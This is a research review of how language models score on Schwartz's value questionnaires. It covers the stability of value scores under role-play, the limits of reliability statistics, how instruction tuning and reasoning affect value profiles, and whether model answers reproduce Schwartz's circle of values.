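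rank-order stability = correlation of *s*(*i*, *v*, *c*₁) with *s*(*i*, *v*, *c*₂) across personas *i*, averaged over the values.

This shows whether, for example, Gandalf still scores higher on benevolence than Sauron after a different conversation. It needs a population of respondents, so one model has to play many people. The table lists the figures for selected models, and a dash marks results the team shows only in charts.

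| Family and model | Within-model, no role | Rank-order, Tolkien characters | Rank-order, real-world personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (8x7B Instruct) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Qwen (72B) | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Mistral (7B Instruct v0.2) | 0.48 | 0.28 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | – | 0.20 | – |
| LLaMA-2 (70B chat) | 0.47 | – | – |
| Phi (Phi-2) | 0.30 | – | – |
| People, ages 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
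| People, ages 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 were generally more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi. No model reached the human level of rank-order stability, even though the people had years to change and the models were only given a new topic of conversation. Some models exceeded the human figures for within-model stability, but Kovač and colleagues do not conclude that these models are as stable as people, because the human figures were measured over years rather than across conversation topics.

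Longer conversations weakened the roles further. When Mixtral, the most stable model, played Tolkien's characters, its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, while its within-model stability stayed high. This could happen if the characters gradually took on one shared profile, since each would keep a steady order of values but differ little from the others. A further analysis confirmed this drift, which the team suspects comes from training the model as a helpful assistant.

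The team also checked whether the scores were related to behaviour. In a donation task, each Tolkien character met beggars who were elves, dwarves, orcs, humans or hobbits, and chose how many of ten coins to give. For the more stable models, characters who scored higher on universalism and benevolence gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. These directions match Schwartz's theory, but the relation was weak. Even Mixtral's correlation between benevolence and donations was below 0.3, which means benevolence accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in donations. The donations were also not very stable across conversations, and the highest rank-order stability was 0.31. The highest was 0.16 in a task about returning a lost bag, but three models reached at least 0.66 in a task about time for religious practice.

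All of these models are now old, and the closest repeats on newer ones use other measures. GYROval tests 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having them choose between two defensible actions. Didenko and colleagues varied the model's role in the scenario. Models chose the secular or emancipative option in 80% of cases when they judged someone else's behaviour, 67% when they gave advice and 57% when they acted as an agent. But each role had its own scenarios, so their content may explain part of this difference. The ranking of the models was steadier than the percentages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both dimensions, though T-Lite moved between 19th and fourth place on one of them. So for newer models too, a score from one kind of question may not hold for another, even where the most extreme models keep their ranks.

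### What reliability statistics mean for a model

Researchers often defend a model's profile by reporting that it is reliable. For a value with *k* items whose ratings have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the standardised form of Cronbach's alpha is

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*).

With three items and an average correlation of 0.5 between them, Cronbach's alpha is 0.75. The correlations are calculated across respondents, so alpha depends on what counts as a respondent. If one model gives identical answers in every run, alpha is undefined because the ratings don't vary, even though the answers are perfectly repeatable. If its answers differ slightly between runs, alpha measures only whether random changes in one item's ratings accompany changes in another's. Pooling several models, as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues did, makes alpha depend mostly on differences between the models.

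A high alpha can also come from a tendency to agree. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), Meyer and colleagues examined 29 personality and risk scales. Many such scales contain reversed items, so a person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". According to the summary by Didenko and colleagues, answers to the two kinds of item correlated at −.69 to −.82 in people, but at +.61 to +.81 in 56 language models. Models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with its opposite. The models' alpha was .85 to .96 on scales without reversed items, but fell to around zero or below on scales with equal numbers of regular and reversed items.

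Every PVQ item describes someone to whom a value is important, so the questionnaire has no reversed items that would reveal a tendency to agree with everything. Centring the ratings removes this tendency if it is equal across items, but an alpha calculated from uncentred ratings can be high just because of it.

Repeated runs have a similar limit. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models 30 times on each scenario at temperature 0, which gave 6,750 answers per model. Answers to the same scenario were nearly identical, with a median correlation of ρ = 0.985 within a scenario. The usual correction divides the number of answers by

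1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of runs.

Here the divisor is 29.6, so 6,750 answers provide about as much information as 228 independent ones, hardly more than the number in a single run through the scenarios. Didenko and colleagues also cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised a coefficient of generalisability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

Repeating the same prompt makes it clearer how a model answers that exact prompt, but cannot show whether the prompt measures what the researcher intended. A model that denies having ambitions will do so in all ten runs, and its low achievement score will look very reliable. A researcher learns more from the same number of runs by varying the order of the options, the instruction or the preceding conversation, because the spread of the results then includes the effects of those choices.

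### Whether a model has a default profile

Kovač and colleagues concluded in 2023 that researchers should treat a language model as a superposition of perspectives rather than as an individual. Training texts come from many people and communities, and each prompt brings out one of their perspectives. On this view, a questionnaire given without other context is just another prompt, and the profile it produces is no more the model's own than the profile produced under any other prompt.

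Hadar-Shoval and colleagues reply that a model could have a stable value profile even if it can answer in different styles. A person can guess how someone from another culture would fill in the questionnaire and still have values of their own. They suggest that a model can likewise describe how various people would respond and still have a basic profile, formed by its training data, its developers' choices and user feedback. They allow that future systems might adopt a different set of values on demand.

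The comparison with a person works for assigned roles but not for the experiment with unrelated conversations. GPT-3.5 had no assigned role when it answered after a joke, and people do not usually reorder their values after telling a joke. Defenders of a default profile therefore have to say in which contexts it should appear. Some later results support them. Mixtral's profile without a role was similar after all five topics, and the Tolkien characters it played drifted towards a shared profile as conversations grew longer. If that shared profile matches the one Mixtral reports without a role, the drift is evidence that the model returns to a default. If the shared profile depends on the topic of the conversation, the drift favours the view of Kovač and colleagues.

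A broader test would give many current models the same Schwartz items in the same everyday contexts, then measure how much of the variation in centred scores comes from the model, the context and the combination of the two. If models have default profiles, most of the variation should come from the model. On the opposing view, the context and the combination should account for large shares. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) divided the variation this way for emotions and personality traits in the writing of nine models across five contexts. Agreement between the five rankings of the models averaged 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and random rankings give 0.2. This is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.58 between two contexts. The models kept their broad order across contexts, though their exact ranks changed. If Schwartz scores behave the same way, a questionnaire given in one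 context could separate models with very different profiles but not reliably rank similar ones.

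## Base, chat and reasoning models compared

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model in two stages, and each could change how the model answers a value questionnaire. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests and good answers. In preference training, the model learns to give the kinds of answers that people, or other models, rate more highly. For a reasoning model, developers add a stage that rewards correct results at the end of the chain of thought. Giving one model the same questionnaire after each stage would show how each stage changes its value profile. However, base models are hard to question, so most available comparisons are between finished models.

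### Scoring a model that may not answer

Base models often continue a questionnaire instead of answering it. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Many answers were unusable, especially from the base models, and no difference between the two groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests (the smallest adjusted *p* was .078).

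Leaving out the missing answers can still distort a base model's scores. Suppose a model answers half of the benevolence items, with a mean rating of 4.5 on the scale from 1 to 6. Its mean for all the items could be as low as 2.75 if it would have rated the rest 1, or as high as 5.25 if it would have rated them 6. That 2.5-point range is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest of the 19 values in the human baseline, which is about 2.2 points. A study that scores base models from their written answers therefore has to report how many answers are missing.

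Option probabilities avoid these gaps. But a base model might give the six digits only 5% of its probability in total, while a chat model gives them 98%. Calculating the expected rating rescales both totals to 100%, which hides the difference. A base model might also give all six digits nearly equal probabilities. Its expected rating would then be about 3.5 for every item, and its centred scores would all be close to zero. If instruction tuning then teaches the model the format of a questionnaire, its profile will become more pronounced, even if nothing else about its answers has changed.

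### Before and after instruction tuning

Because Zhang and colleagues calculated their scores from option probabilities, they could include base models. They compared the base and tuned versions of Bloom, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with seven or eight billion parameters. In all three, tuning drew the model's profiles in the 625 invented situations closer together and moved their centre. This move pointed well away from the average human profile in the earlier Llama models, less so in Llama 3.1, and almost straight towards it in Qwen models. The team concludes that the direction depends on how a developer tunes a model, not on the base model's architecture.

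The narrower spread means the tuned models' answers changed less from one situation to the next. The movement of the centre is harder to interpret because the team measured it on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that keeps similar profiles close together but distorts distances and angles. A model's movement towards the human average on such a map could reflect a higher benevolence score, a lower power score or some other change.

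A regression that Zhang and colleagues set up for each value would be more informative:

score = β₀ + β₁ · log(number of parameters) + β₂ · (1 if tuned, 0 if base) + β₃ · (model family) + error.

Here β₂ is the average difference in a value between tuned and base models of the same size and family. If β₂ were clearly positive for benevolence and negative for power, that part of the profile would come from tuning, whereas if it were near zero for both, base models would already have the profile. However, the team bases its conclusions about tuning on the map. They also report that answers became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5, but this trend mixes several causes, since GPT-2 is a small base model and GPT-5 is a much larger reasoning model.

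This is very little evidence about base models. It comes from a few models, most of them small, and from survey opinions relabelled as Schwartz values. It cannot show whether a base model already puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom on one of Schwartz's own questionnaires.

### Value Portrait

Chat and reasoning models are easier to compare. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 of them between February and April 2025. The team wanted items that resemble real conversations. They also distrusted the usual way of linking a text to a value, which is to ask a person or a language model which value the text expresses. They checked 20 texts from each of two existing datasets and found that the label matched the values of the people who agreed with the text for only one text from ValueNet and two from FULCRA.

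They therefore built their items from people's answers. They collected 104 questions in equal numbers from four sources: two collections of messages to chatbots, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five different replies to each question, giving 520 items. About 46 of the 681 participants rated how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, using the PVQ's six answer options. Participants later filled in the PVQ-21. For each item and value, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the ratings and the participants' scores for that value. An item counts towards a value if this correlation is at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

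Some of the links between replies and values are surprising. One reply advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues, because renewing old relationships can be more fulfilling than looking for new ones. It is an achievement item because agreement with it correlated at +0.49 with achievement and at −0.34 with benevolence, the value most readers would probably connect with it.

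A link like this may reveal something that labellers would miss, or it may be a coincidence. With 46 raters, two unrelated measures will have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. Han and colleagues calculated 5,200 correlations with Schwartz values, so chance alone would produce about 220 of that size. They found 549, so over a third of the links could be accidental. The team also found that when an item was linked to two values, those values were usually close together on Schwartz's circle if both correlations had the same sign, and far apart if the signs differed. But accidental links would show the same pattern. A rating that happens to correlate with benevolence will tend to correlate with universalism too, because people's scores on the two values are related.

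The models rated the same replies at temperature 0, under three prompt wordings, each with the answer options in two orders. The team averaged the six ratings and centred the scores. Benevolence, security and self-direction generally scored high, and tradition, power and achievement scored low. Benevolence was the highest value for 24 of the 44 models, and tradition was the lowest for 22. Han and colleagues think instruction tuning and safety training are the likely causes, because both encourage socially desirable answers. They could not test this because they included no base models. Much of the pattern also matches the human ranking and could come from human writing.

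In Value Portrait, security was above the model's own average in 40 of the 44 models, whereas most of the security scores in the 2023 questionnaire study were low. This is partly because the studies use different reference points. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared each model with the human median, and a model can score above its own average on security but still below people. The results are consistent for GPT-3.5, which was the exception on societal security in 2023 and has security as its highest value in Value Portrait.

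The security items also differ in content. In the PVQ, they describe someone to whom safety is important, while in Value Portrait they are pieces of advice that security-minded people agreed with, which are probably often cautious. A chat model trained to advise people carefully may agree with this advice without rating the PVQ portraits highly. Another of the team's results suggests that Value Portrait's security items measure something broader than a concern for safety. When the team told GPT-4o to be guided by benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, but its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Another possible explanation is that careful, caring advice mostly counts as security on this test.

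### Larger models have more pronounced profiles

Han and colleagues used the variance of a model's ten scores to measure how much it distinguishes between values. A model that rates every reply the same has a variance of zero. The table shows this variance by model size, in billions of parameters (B). The Llama figures are calculated from the team's published scores.

| Family | Variance of the ten scores |
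|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 0.004; 70B: 0.046; 405B: 0.211 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B: 0.011; 12B: 0.045; 27B: 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.113; 1.5B: 0.002; 3B: 0.054; 7B: 0.108; 14B: 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5B: 0.065; 7B: 0.018; 14B: 0.115 |

The variance grows with size, except in the smallest model of each of the two Qwen-based families. Han and colleagues suggest that very small models may have different value tendencies. The 0.5B model does have an odd profile, with stimulation highest and universalism lowest. But such a small model may also respond more to the wording or position of an option than to the content of a reply, which could produce an uneven profile by accident.

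Comparisons between training stages need to account for model size. The Llama 8B model has a nearly flat profile, although it is a chat model like the 405B version, so instruction tuning alone does not guarantee a pronounced profile, at least on this test. A researcher who compared a small base model with a large chat model could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of training.

### Chat models and their reasoning versions

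The most useful comparisons in Value Portrait are between reasoning models and closely related chat models. Han and colleagues use "base models" to mean these chat models, which answer without a chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as a separate version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the chat version and the second is for the reasoning version. The variances in the last row are again calculated from the published scores.

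| Value | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | DeepSeek V3 and R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.32 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 → 0.95 | 0.65 → 0.81 | 0.51 → 0.78 |
| Self-direction | 0.40 → 0.71 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.34 → 0.70 |
| Security | 0.45 → 0.69 | 0.49 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.34 |
| Tradition | −0.65 → −0.46 | −0.14 → −0.10 | −0.44 → −0.55 |
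| Achievement | −0.33 → −0.48 | −0.37 → −0.39 | −0.26 → −0.34 |
| Power | −0.35 → −0.37 | −0.34 → −0.28 | −0.20 → −0.20 |
| Variance of all ten scores | 0.17 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.21 |

Universalism and benevolence are higher in all three reasoning versions. Han and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning may reinforce certain ethical orientations. But self-direction, which is not an especially ethical value in Schwartz's theory, rose about as much as benevolence. The variance also rose in every pair, as it does in larger models. Reasoning may therefore make the models distinguish more sharply between replies in general, which would raise scores already high and lower those already low. This does not explain why security fell in Gemini and DeepSeek, where it was already high.

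These changes are about as large as the differences between releases of a single chat model. Three versions of GPT-4o from May to November 2024 ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 on benevolence and from 0.26 to 0.47 on universalism. Gemini's increases are smaller than those ranges, and Claude's and DeepSeek's are similar in size. The result is more convincing because universalism, benevolence and self-direction all rose in three pairs from three companies.

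Han and colleagues compared two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, with the average of six GPT models. Both reasoning models scored higher on benevolence, at 0.72 for o1-mini and 0.82 for o3-mini, against a GPT average of 0.49. On universalism, o3-mini scored 0.72, but o1-mini scored 0.23, close to the GPT average of 0.24. The reasoning models differ from the GPT models in more than reasoning, so the differences in scores may have other causes.

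Another pair of models in the data shares the base model Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba tuned one version as an ordinary chat model, and DeepSeek trained the other on reasoning texts generated by R1. The two versions scored nearly the same on the self-transcendence values, universalism (0.35 for the chat version and 0.30 for the reasoning version) and benevolence (0.68 and 0.72), so a reasoning model does not always score higher on these values than a chat model from the same base. The reasoning version scored much higher on tradition (−0.12 against −0.78) and lower on security (0.47 against 0.81) and self-direction (0.09 against 0.33).

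Zhang and colleagues instead tested the chain of thought by asking models for a direct answer, then adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" and comparing the scores. The largest average increases were for hedonism (+0.056) and achievement (+0.047), while power fell slightly (−0.014) and universalism and benevolence changed little. These scores run from 0 to 1, so an increase of 0.056 equals 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The effect is about as large as the changes in Value Portrait, but it affects different values.

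The studies used different kinds of items, which may explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which values each World Values Survey item expresses. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although it fits Schwartz's benevolence more naturally. A rise in "hedonism" on such a scale may mean something quite different from a rise on a Schwartz questionnaire. The survey scores are also uncentred, so they will rise if a model agrees with more statements after reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also told models with and without reasoning training to think step by step, whereas the reasoning models in Value Portrait had been trained to write long chains of thought.

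The step-by-step instruction also reduced the models' overall sensitivity to the invented situations by 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39 on the team's measure. Their responses to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy weakened, but their response to risk in the community became 13% stronger. If reasoning models behave the same way on Schwartz's questionnaires, their profiles should be steadier than those of chat models in most contexts, but not in those involving danger.

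### What could produce the profile

Chat models rate benevolence high and power and tradition low, and this may have more than one cause. The possible causes lead to different predictions about a base model and about a model whose thinking can be switched on and off.

| Candidate cause | Prediction for the base model | Prediction for thinking off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | It already has most of the profile | Little change |
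| Preference data | It lacks the parts of the profile that raters reward | Little change |
| Harmlessness training | It scores lower on security and higher on power than the chat model | Security rises if the model writes about risks |
| Assistant character | It shows the profile only when the prompt presents an AI assistant as the speaker | The profile becomes stronger if the model writes about how an assistant should answer |
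| The chain of thought itself | None | The scores change although the model is the same |

The simplest explanation for whatever models share with people is the training text, which probably reflects its writers' priorities. Zhang and colleagues add an argument about compression, citing an estimate that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, which adds up to far less than its training text contains. They reason that the model has to keep general regularities and discard particular facts, and that these regularities include habits of judgement. On this account, larger base models should already have distinct profiles. The argument does not explain why a model should end up with one set of priorities rather than another, because a compressed model could still reproduce many different writers' views.

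Preference data could change a model's value profile if raters favour answers that sound considerate and modest. The instruction-tuned and preference-trained models should then differ, and the difference should vary with the raters. In Value Portrait, the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT scored 0.40 on benevolence and 0.06 on universalism, below all three of the other GPT-4o releases. Han and colleagues suspect that optimisation for chat caused the difference, though OpenAI may have changed other things as well. If they are right, further training on users' preferences can make a profile flatter and doesn't always push models towards socially approved values.

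Harmlessness training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid causing damage. It could explain the high security scores in Value Portrait, where the items are pieces of advice, and low power scores. It is a weaker explanation for high self-direction scores, because people who value self-direction want to choose for themselves, and a cautious model might restrict choices. A developer could test this explanation by giving the items to two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had harmlessness training.

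Chat models may answer the questionnaire as the assistant character, the helpful AI persona in which they normally write. This explanation fits DeepSeek R1's denial that it has personal goals or ambitions. It may also explain the low tradition scores, since an AI assistant has no family customs or religion of its own to keep. To test it, a researcher could give a base model one transcript in which an AI assistant fills in the questionnaire and another in which an unspecified person does. If the chat model's profile appeared only in the first, the base model would already have learned how such a character answers, and tuning would just have made that character the default.

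Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the clearest evidence that the chain of thought itself affects scores. Its training was the same with thinking on and off, so the 0.30 increase in benevolence must come from the thinking mode, apart from any random variation between runs. Comparing DeepSeek V3 with R1 cannot isolate this effect, because R1 also had different training. Testing a reasoning model with its thinking switched off would separate the two effects. The higher scores would come from reasoning training if they remained, and from the text the model writes before answering if they fell to the ordinary chat model's level. In that second case, a researcher could check whether the text discusses the advice itself or how an AI assistant is supposed to respond.

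## Whether model answers reproduce the circle of human values

Schwartz's circle is a pattern of correlations, unlike a value profile, which consists of averages. The correlations exist only because people differ from one another. A single language model is not a population, so a researcher looking for the circle in its answers first has to decide what counts as a respondent. There are three options, and a circle would mean something different under each.

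| Respondents | What differs between them | What a circle would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training data, size and tuning | Models that favour one value also favour its neighbours |
| Repeated runs of one model without a role | The random choice of tokens | When chance raises one value in a run, its neighbours rise in the same run |
| Roles that one model plays | The person described in the prompt | The model gives each person compatible values |

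Repeated runs can produce a circle only if the model's earlier answers are in the prompt. If a researcher sends each item in a separate conversation, the ratings vary independently and correlate only by chance. When the researcher assigns the model different roles, the ratings can correlate even across separate conversations, because every prompt contains the role.

### From ratings to a map

Rozen and colleagues tested both repeated runs and roles on GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Each model filled in the PVQ-RR 300 times under each of five prompts. The plain prompt contained only the questionnaire's instruction, so its 300 runs differed mainly by chance. The other four prompts also told the model whom to answer as:

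- a title and surname, with 60 of the 300 names from each of five ethnic groups;
- a random combination of age, gender, occupation and hobby;
- a persona of two or three sentences that the model had written itself;
- a person who holds one stated value (value anchoring), for example a person who is "obeying all rules and laws".

The team took the phrases for value anchoring from another questionnaire, the Best–Worst Refined Values scale, which has one phrase for each of the 19 values. They then followed five steps to compare each set of 300 runs with people.

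1. They scored every run for the 19 values.
2. They calculated the correlation between each pair of values across the 300 runs, which gives 171 correlations.
3. They used MDS to turn these correlations into a map.
4. They rotated this map onto the human map from the data of Schwartz and Cieciuch. This step, called Procrustes analysis, is necessary because MDS determines only the distances between points, so the same map can come out turned or mirrored.
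5. They measured how far each value was from its place on the human map, squared the distances and added them up.

The usual form of Procrustes analysis also scales both maps to the same size, and the published figures are consistent with that. The sum is then 0 for identical maps and averages about 0.92 if one map consists of 19 randomly placed points. The table gives the sums at temperature 0. A dash means the team could not calculate a figure.

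| Model | Plain | Name | Demographic details | Written persona | Value anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | – | 0.23 | – | 0.31 | 0.16 |

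With the plain prompt, GPT-4's map was no closer to the human one than random points. Gemma 2 27B gave some values the same score in every run, so those values had no correlations. With value anchoring, every model came close to the human map at both temperatures, with sums between 0.10 and 0.23. Rozen and colleagues conclude that this prompt works best. That holds for most models, but at temperature 0.7 GPT-4 did equally well with written personas (0.22 for both), and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic details (0.15 against 0.17).

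The team also calculated the rank correlation between each model's average order of values and the human order. It was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, but very low for GPT-4 with the plain prompt. A model can match the human order without matching the circle. Based on its published ranks, Gemini Pro's order at temperature 0 correlates with the human order at 0.84 with the names prompt and 0.79 with the value anchoring prompt, but its map is far from the human one with names (0.71) and close to it with value anchoring (0.11).

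A sum of 0.10 is harder to judge, because Rozen and colleagues do not report how far single human groups are from the pooled human map. Human answers also vary in how well they form the circle. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 correlation tables from 251,239 people and sorted them into eight clusters with similar patterns. Only three clusters fitted a circular model well and also matched the order that Schwartz predicts. Steinmetz and colleagues add that MDS is known to be biased towards showing a circle, so a round map is weak evidence by itself. Rozen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the position of each value, since a round map with the values in the wrong order would get a poor score.

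### Why value anchoring produces a circle

The value-anchoring prompt names one value, and the model has to work out how a person with that value would rate the other 18. To see how models do this, Rozen and colleagues lined up the runs so that the anchored value was always at position zero, with the rest in their order around the circle, and averaged the scores. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours nearly as high and the values on the opposite side lowest. A sine curve fitted the averages well for all the models except Gemma 2 9B.

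Such a curve is enough to produce the circle. Suppose value *i* sits at angle θᵢ on the circle and the role's anchor at angle φ. The model's score for the value is then

score of *i* = *m*ᵢ + *A* cos(θᵢ − φ),

where *m*ᵢ is the average score for that value over all roles and *A* is how strongly the role changes the scores. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the cosine term averages zero over the roles. The covariance of two values *i* and *j* is therefore the average of

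*A*² cos(θᵢ − φ) cos(θⱼ − φ) = ½*A*² cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + ½*A*² cos(θᵢ + θⱼ − 2φ).

The last term also averages zero when φ goes evenly round the circle. This leaves ½*A*² cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) as the covariance. Setting *i* = *j* shows that the variance of each value is ½*A*², and dividing the covariance by the variance gives

correlation of *i* and *j* = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

The correlation of two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then recovers the circle exactly if it converts a correlation *r* into the distance √(2 − 2*r*), because that is the distance between two points on a circle of radius 1 when the cosine of the angle between them is *r*.

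Real answers also contain noise. If each score has independent noise with variance σ², every correlation shrinks by the same factor:

correlation = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) · ½*A*² / (½*A*² + σ²).

For example, if a role moves scores by up to 1.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75, the factor is two thirds.

| Angle between the values | Correlation without noise | Correlation with noise |
|---|---|---|
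| 40° (neighbours, if the circle has nine equal wedges) | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 180° (opposites) | −1 | −0.67 |

Noise weakens the correlations between values but doesn't change their order. These correlations can be very weak in human behaviour. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people expressed in their conversations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values on the circle and −0.17 between opposite ones.

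The derivation also explains how Gemini Pro could match the human order but not the circle. The average order of the values depends only on the *m*ᵢ. These cancel out of the correlations, so the circle depends only on the angles. The reverse is also possible, since a model could rank power first and still produce a perfect circle.

The circle under value anchoring is therefore evidence that a model has learned how values relate, but not that it holds any of them. Someone who had read about Schwartz's theory could fill in the questionnaire for 19 imaginary people, and the answers would form a circle whatever that person's own values were. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent priorities, but that suitable prompts can make a model produce a population of coherent individuals.

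Still, the prompt does not fully determine the result, because it contains nothing about values other than the anchored one. The anchored value's high score is unremarkable, since some anchoring phrases nearly repeat the questionnaire. The phrase for interpersonal conformity, for instance, is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and one of the items describes someone to whom it is important never to annoy anyone. When Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models the items in sequence instead of as a single block, value anchoring again produced maps close to the human one, with sums of 0.14 for the larger model and 0.18 for the smaller.

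### The circle in the wording of the items

Much of the circle can be recovered from the text of the questionnaire items, without a person or model answering them. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) gave the 57 PVQ-RR items to embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The best of these models produced 4,096 numbers per item. The researchers treated each number as one respondent's rating of the item, then calculated correlations between the human values as they would for people.

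Almost none of the correlations were negative at first, because all the items share so much wording and grammar. The team therefore subtracted the average of all 57 items' lists from each list. The correlations between the 19 values then had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ones, accounting for 55% of their variance. MDS produced a roughly circular map. After it was rotated onto the human map, the agreement coefficients for its two dimensions were 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both dimensions count equally, this corresponds to a sum of about 0.28 on the scale that Rozen and colleagues used. That is almost as close as GPT-4 came with value anchoring (0.23) and closer than most models came with names.

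Pellert and colleagues present their method as a cheap complement to human ratings. It also offers a simple explanation of how a chat model could produce the circle, since rating items by their similarity in meaning to the model's role would reproduce most of it. The method's scores had similar reliability to people's, with Cronbach's alpha averaging 0.77 across the 19 values, compared with 0.70 in people. The PVQ-RR is freely available online, so the embedding model may have seen the questionnaire or descriptions of the theory in training. Pellert and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter much, because they never told the model what they were looking for.

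Rozen and colleagues see a difficulty for the idea that models learn the circle from text, because earlier researchers who counted value-related words in newspapers and social media often did not find the relations that Schwartz predicts. One possible reason is that a text can present both sides of a dilemma that a person would tend to resolve. But word counts ignore context, and the embedding result suggests that the relations are present in the meaning of whole sentences. Rozen and colleagues also consider fine-tuning as a possible source of the circle and propose testing a model at several points in its training.

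### Characters without a stated value

Value anchoring provides roles spread evenly around the circle, which the derivation requires. A harder test is to have a model play characters whose values it has to infer. The *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from the Flowers Team at the French research institute INRIA, does this with 50 characters. It extends the role-playing tests of Kovač and colleagues and also presents each PVQ-40 item separately.

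For each model, the team correlates the 40 items across the characters and uses MDS to place the items on a plane, starting from their positions on Schwartz's circle. Stress measures how closely the distances on the map match those implied by the correlations. A Stress of 0 is a perfect fit, and the team calls 0.1 fair and 0.2 poor. The team also runs confirmatory factor analyses to test whether items for the same value belong together. The comparative fit index (CFI) from these analyses should be above 0.90. The table shows some of the 31 open models on the list in August 2026 and a dummy baseline.

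| Model | Stress | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.151 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.159 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.181 | 0.719 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.195 | 0.698 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.247 | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.292 | 0.457 |
| Dummy baseline | 0.293 | 0.376 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Stress, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B has the highest CFI. No model reaches a fair Stress or an acceptable CFI, though 18 of the 31 have a Stress below 0.2. The smallest models score about as poorly as the baseline. Models that keep their characters stable across conversations tend to have lower Stress, which makes sense because a character that changes with the topic adds noise to every correlation.

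Stress tests the circle less strictly than the comparison with the human map does, because it measures how well two dimensions can represent the correlations, whether or not the values are in Schwartz's order. Starting MDS from the theoretical circle favours that order, but the points can move away from it. Stress also tends to rise with the number of points, so the figures for 40 items may look worse than they would for ten values. Analysing a sample of 50 people in the same way would show how much of the poor fit is due to the models, but the Flowers Team lists no stress figure for such a sample.

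The available evidence for newer models is less direct. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gave value profiles to four models and published MDS maps of the ten basic values. From visual inspection, it concludes that the maps suggest the models can capture the circular relations. But if the profiles came from real people, they already contained the human correlations, and a model could reproduce the circle just by following its instructions.

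### Correlations across four models

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues come closest to testing the circle across different models. They gave the questionnaire to four models ten times each, calculated the correlations between the ten basic values across all 40 runs, and reported that the strong correlations were similar to those in Schwartz's model. They cite this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid for language models.

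Their own table shows otherwise. On Schwartz's circle, the following values are neighbours, so each pair should correlate positively.

| Neighbouring values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Self-direction and stimulation | −0.47 |
| Stimulation and hedonism | 0.78 |
| Hedonism and achievement | 0.75 |
| Achievement and power | −0.07 |
| Power and security | 0.06 |
| Security and conformity | −0.46 |
| Security and tradition | −0.41 |
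| Conformity and tradition | 0.62 |
| Conformity and benevolence | −0.55 |
| Tradition and benevolence | −0.41 |
| Benevolence and universalism | 0.45 |
| Universalism and self-direction | 0.00 |

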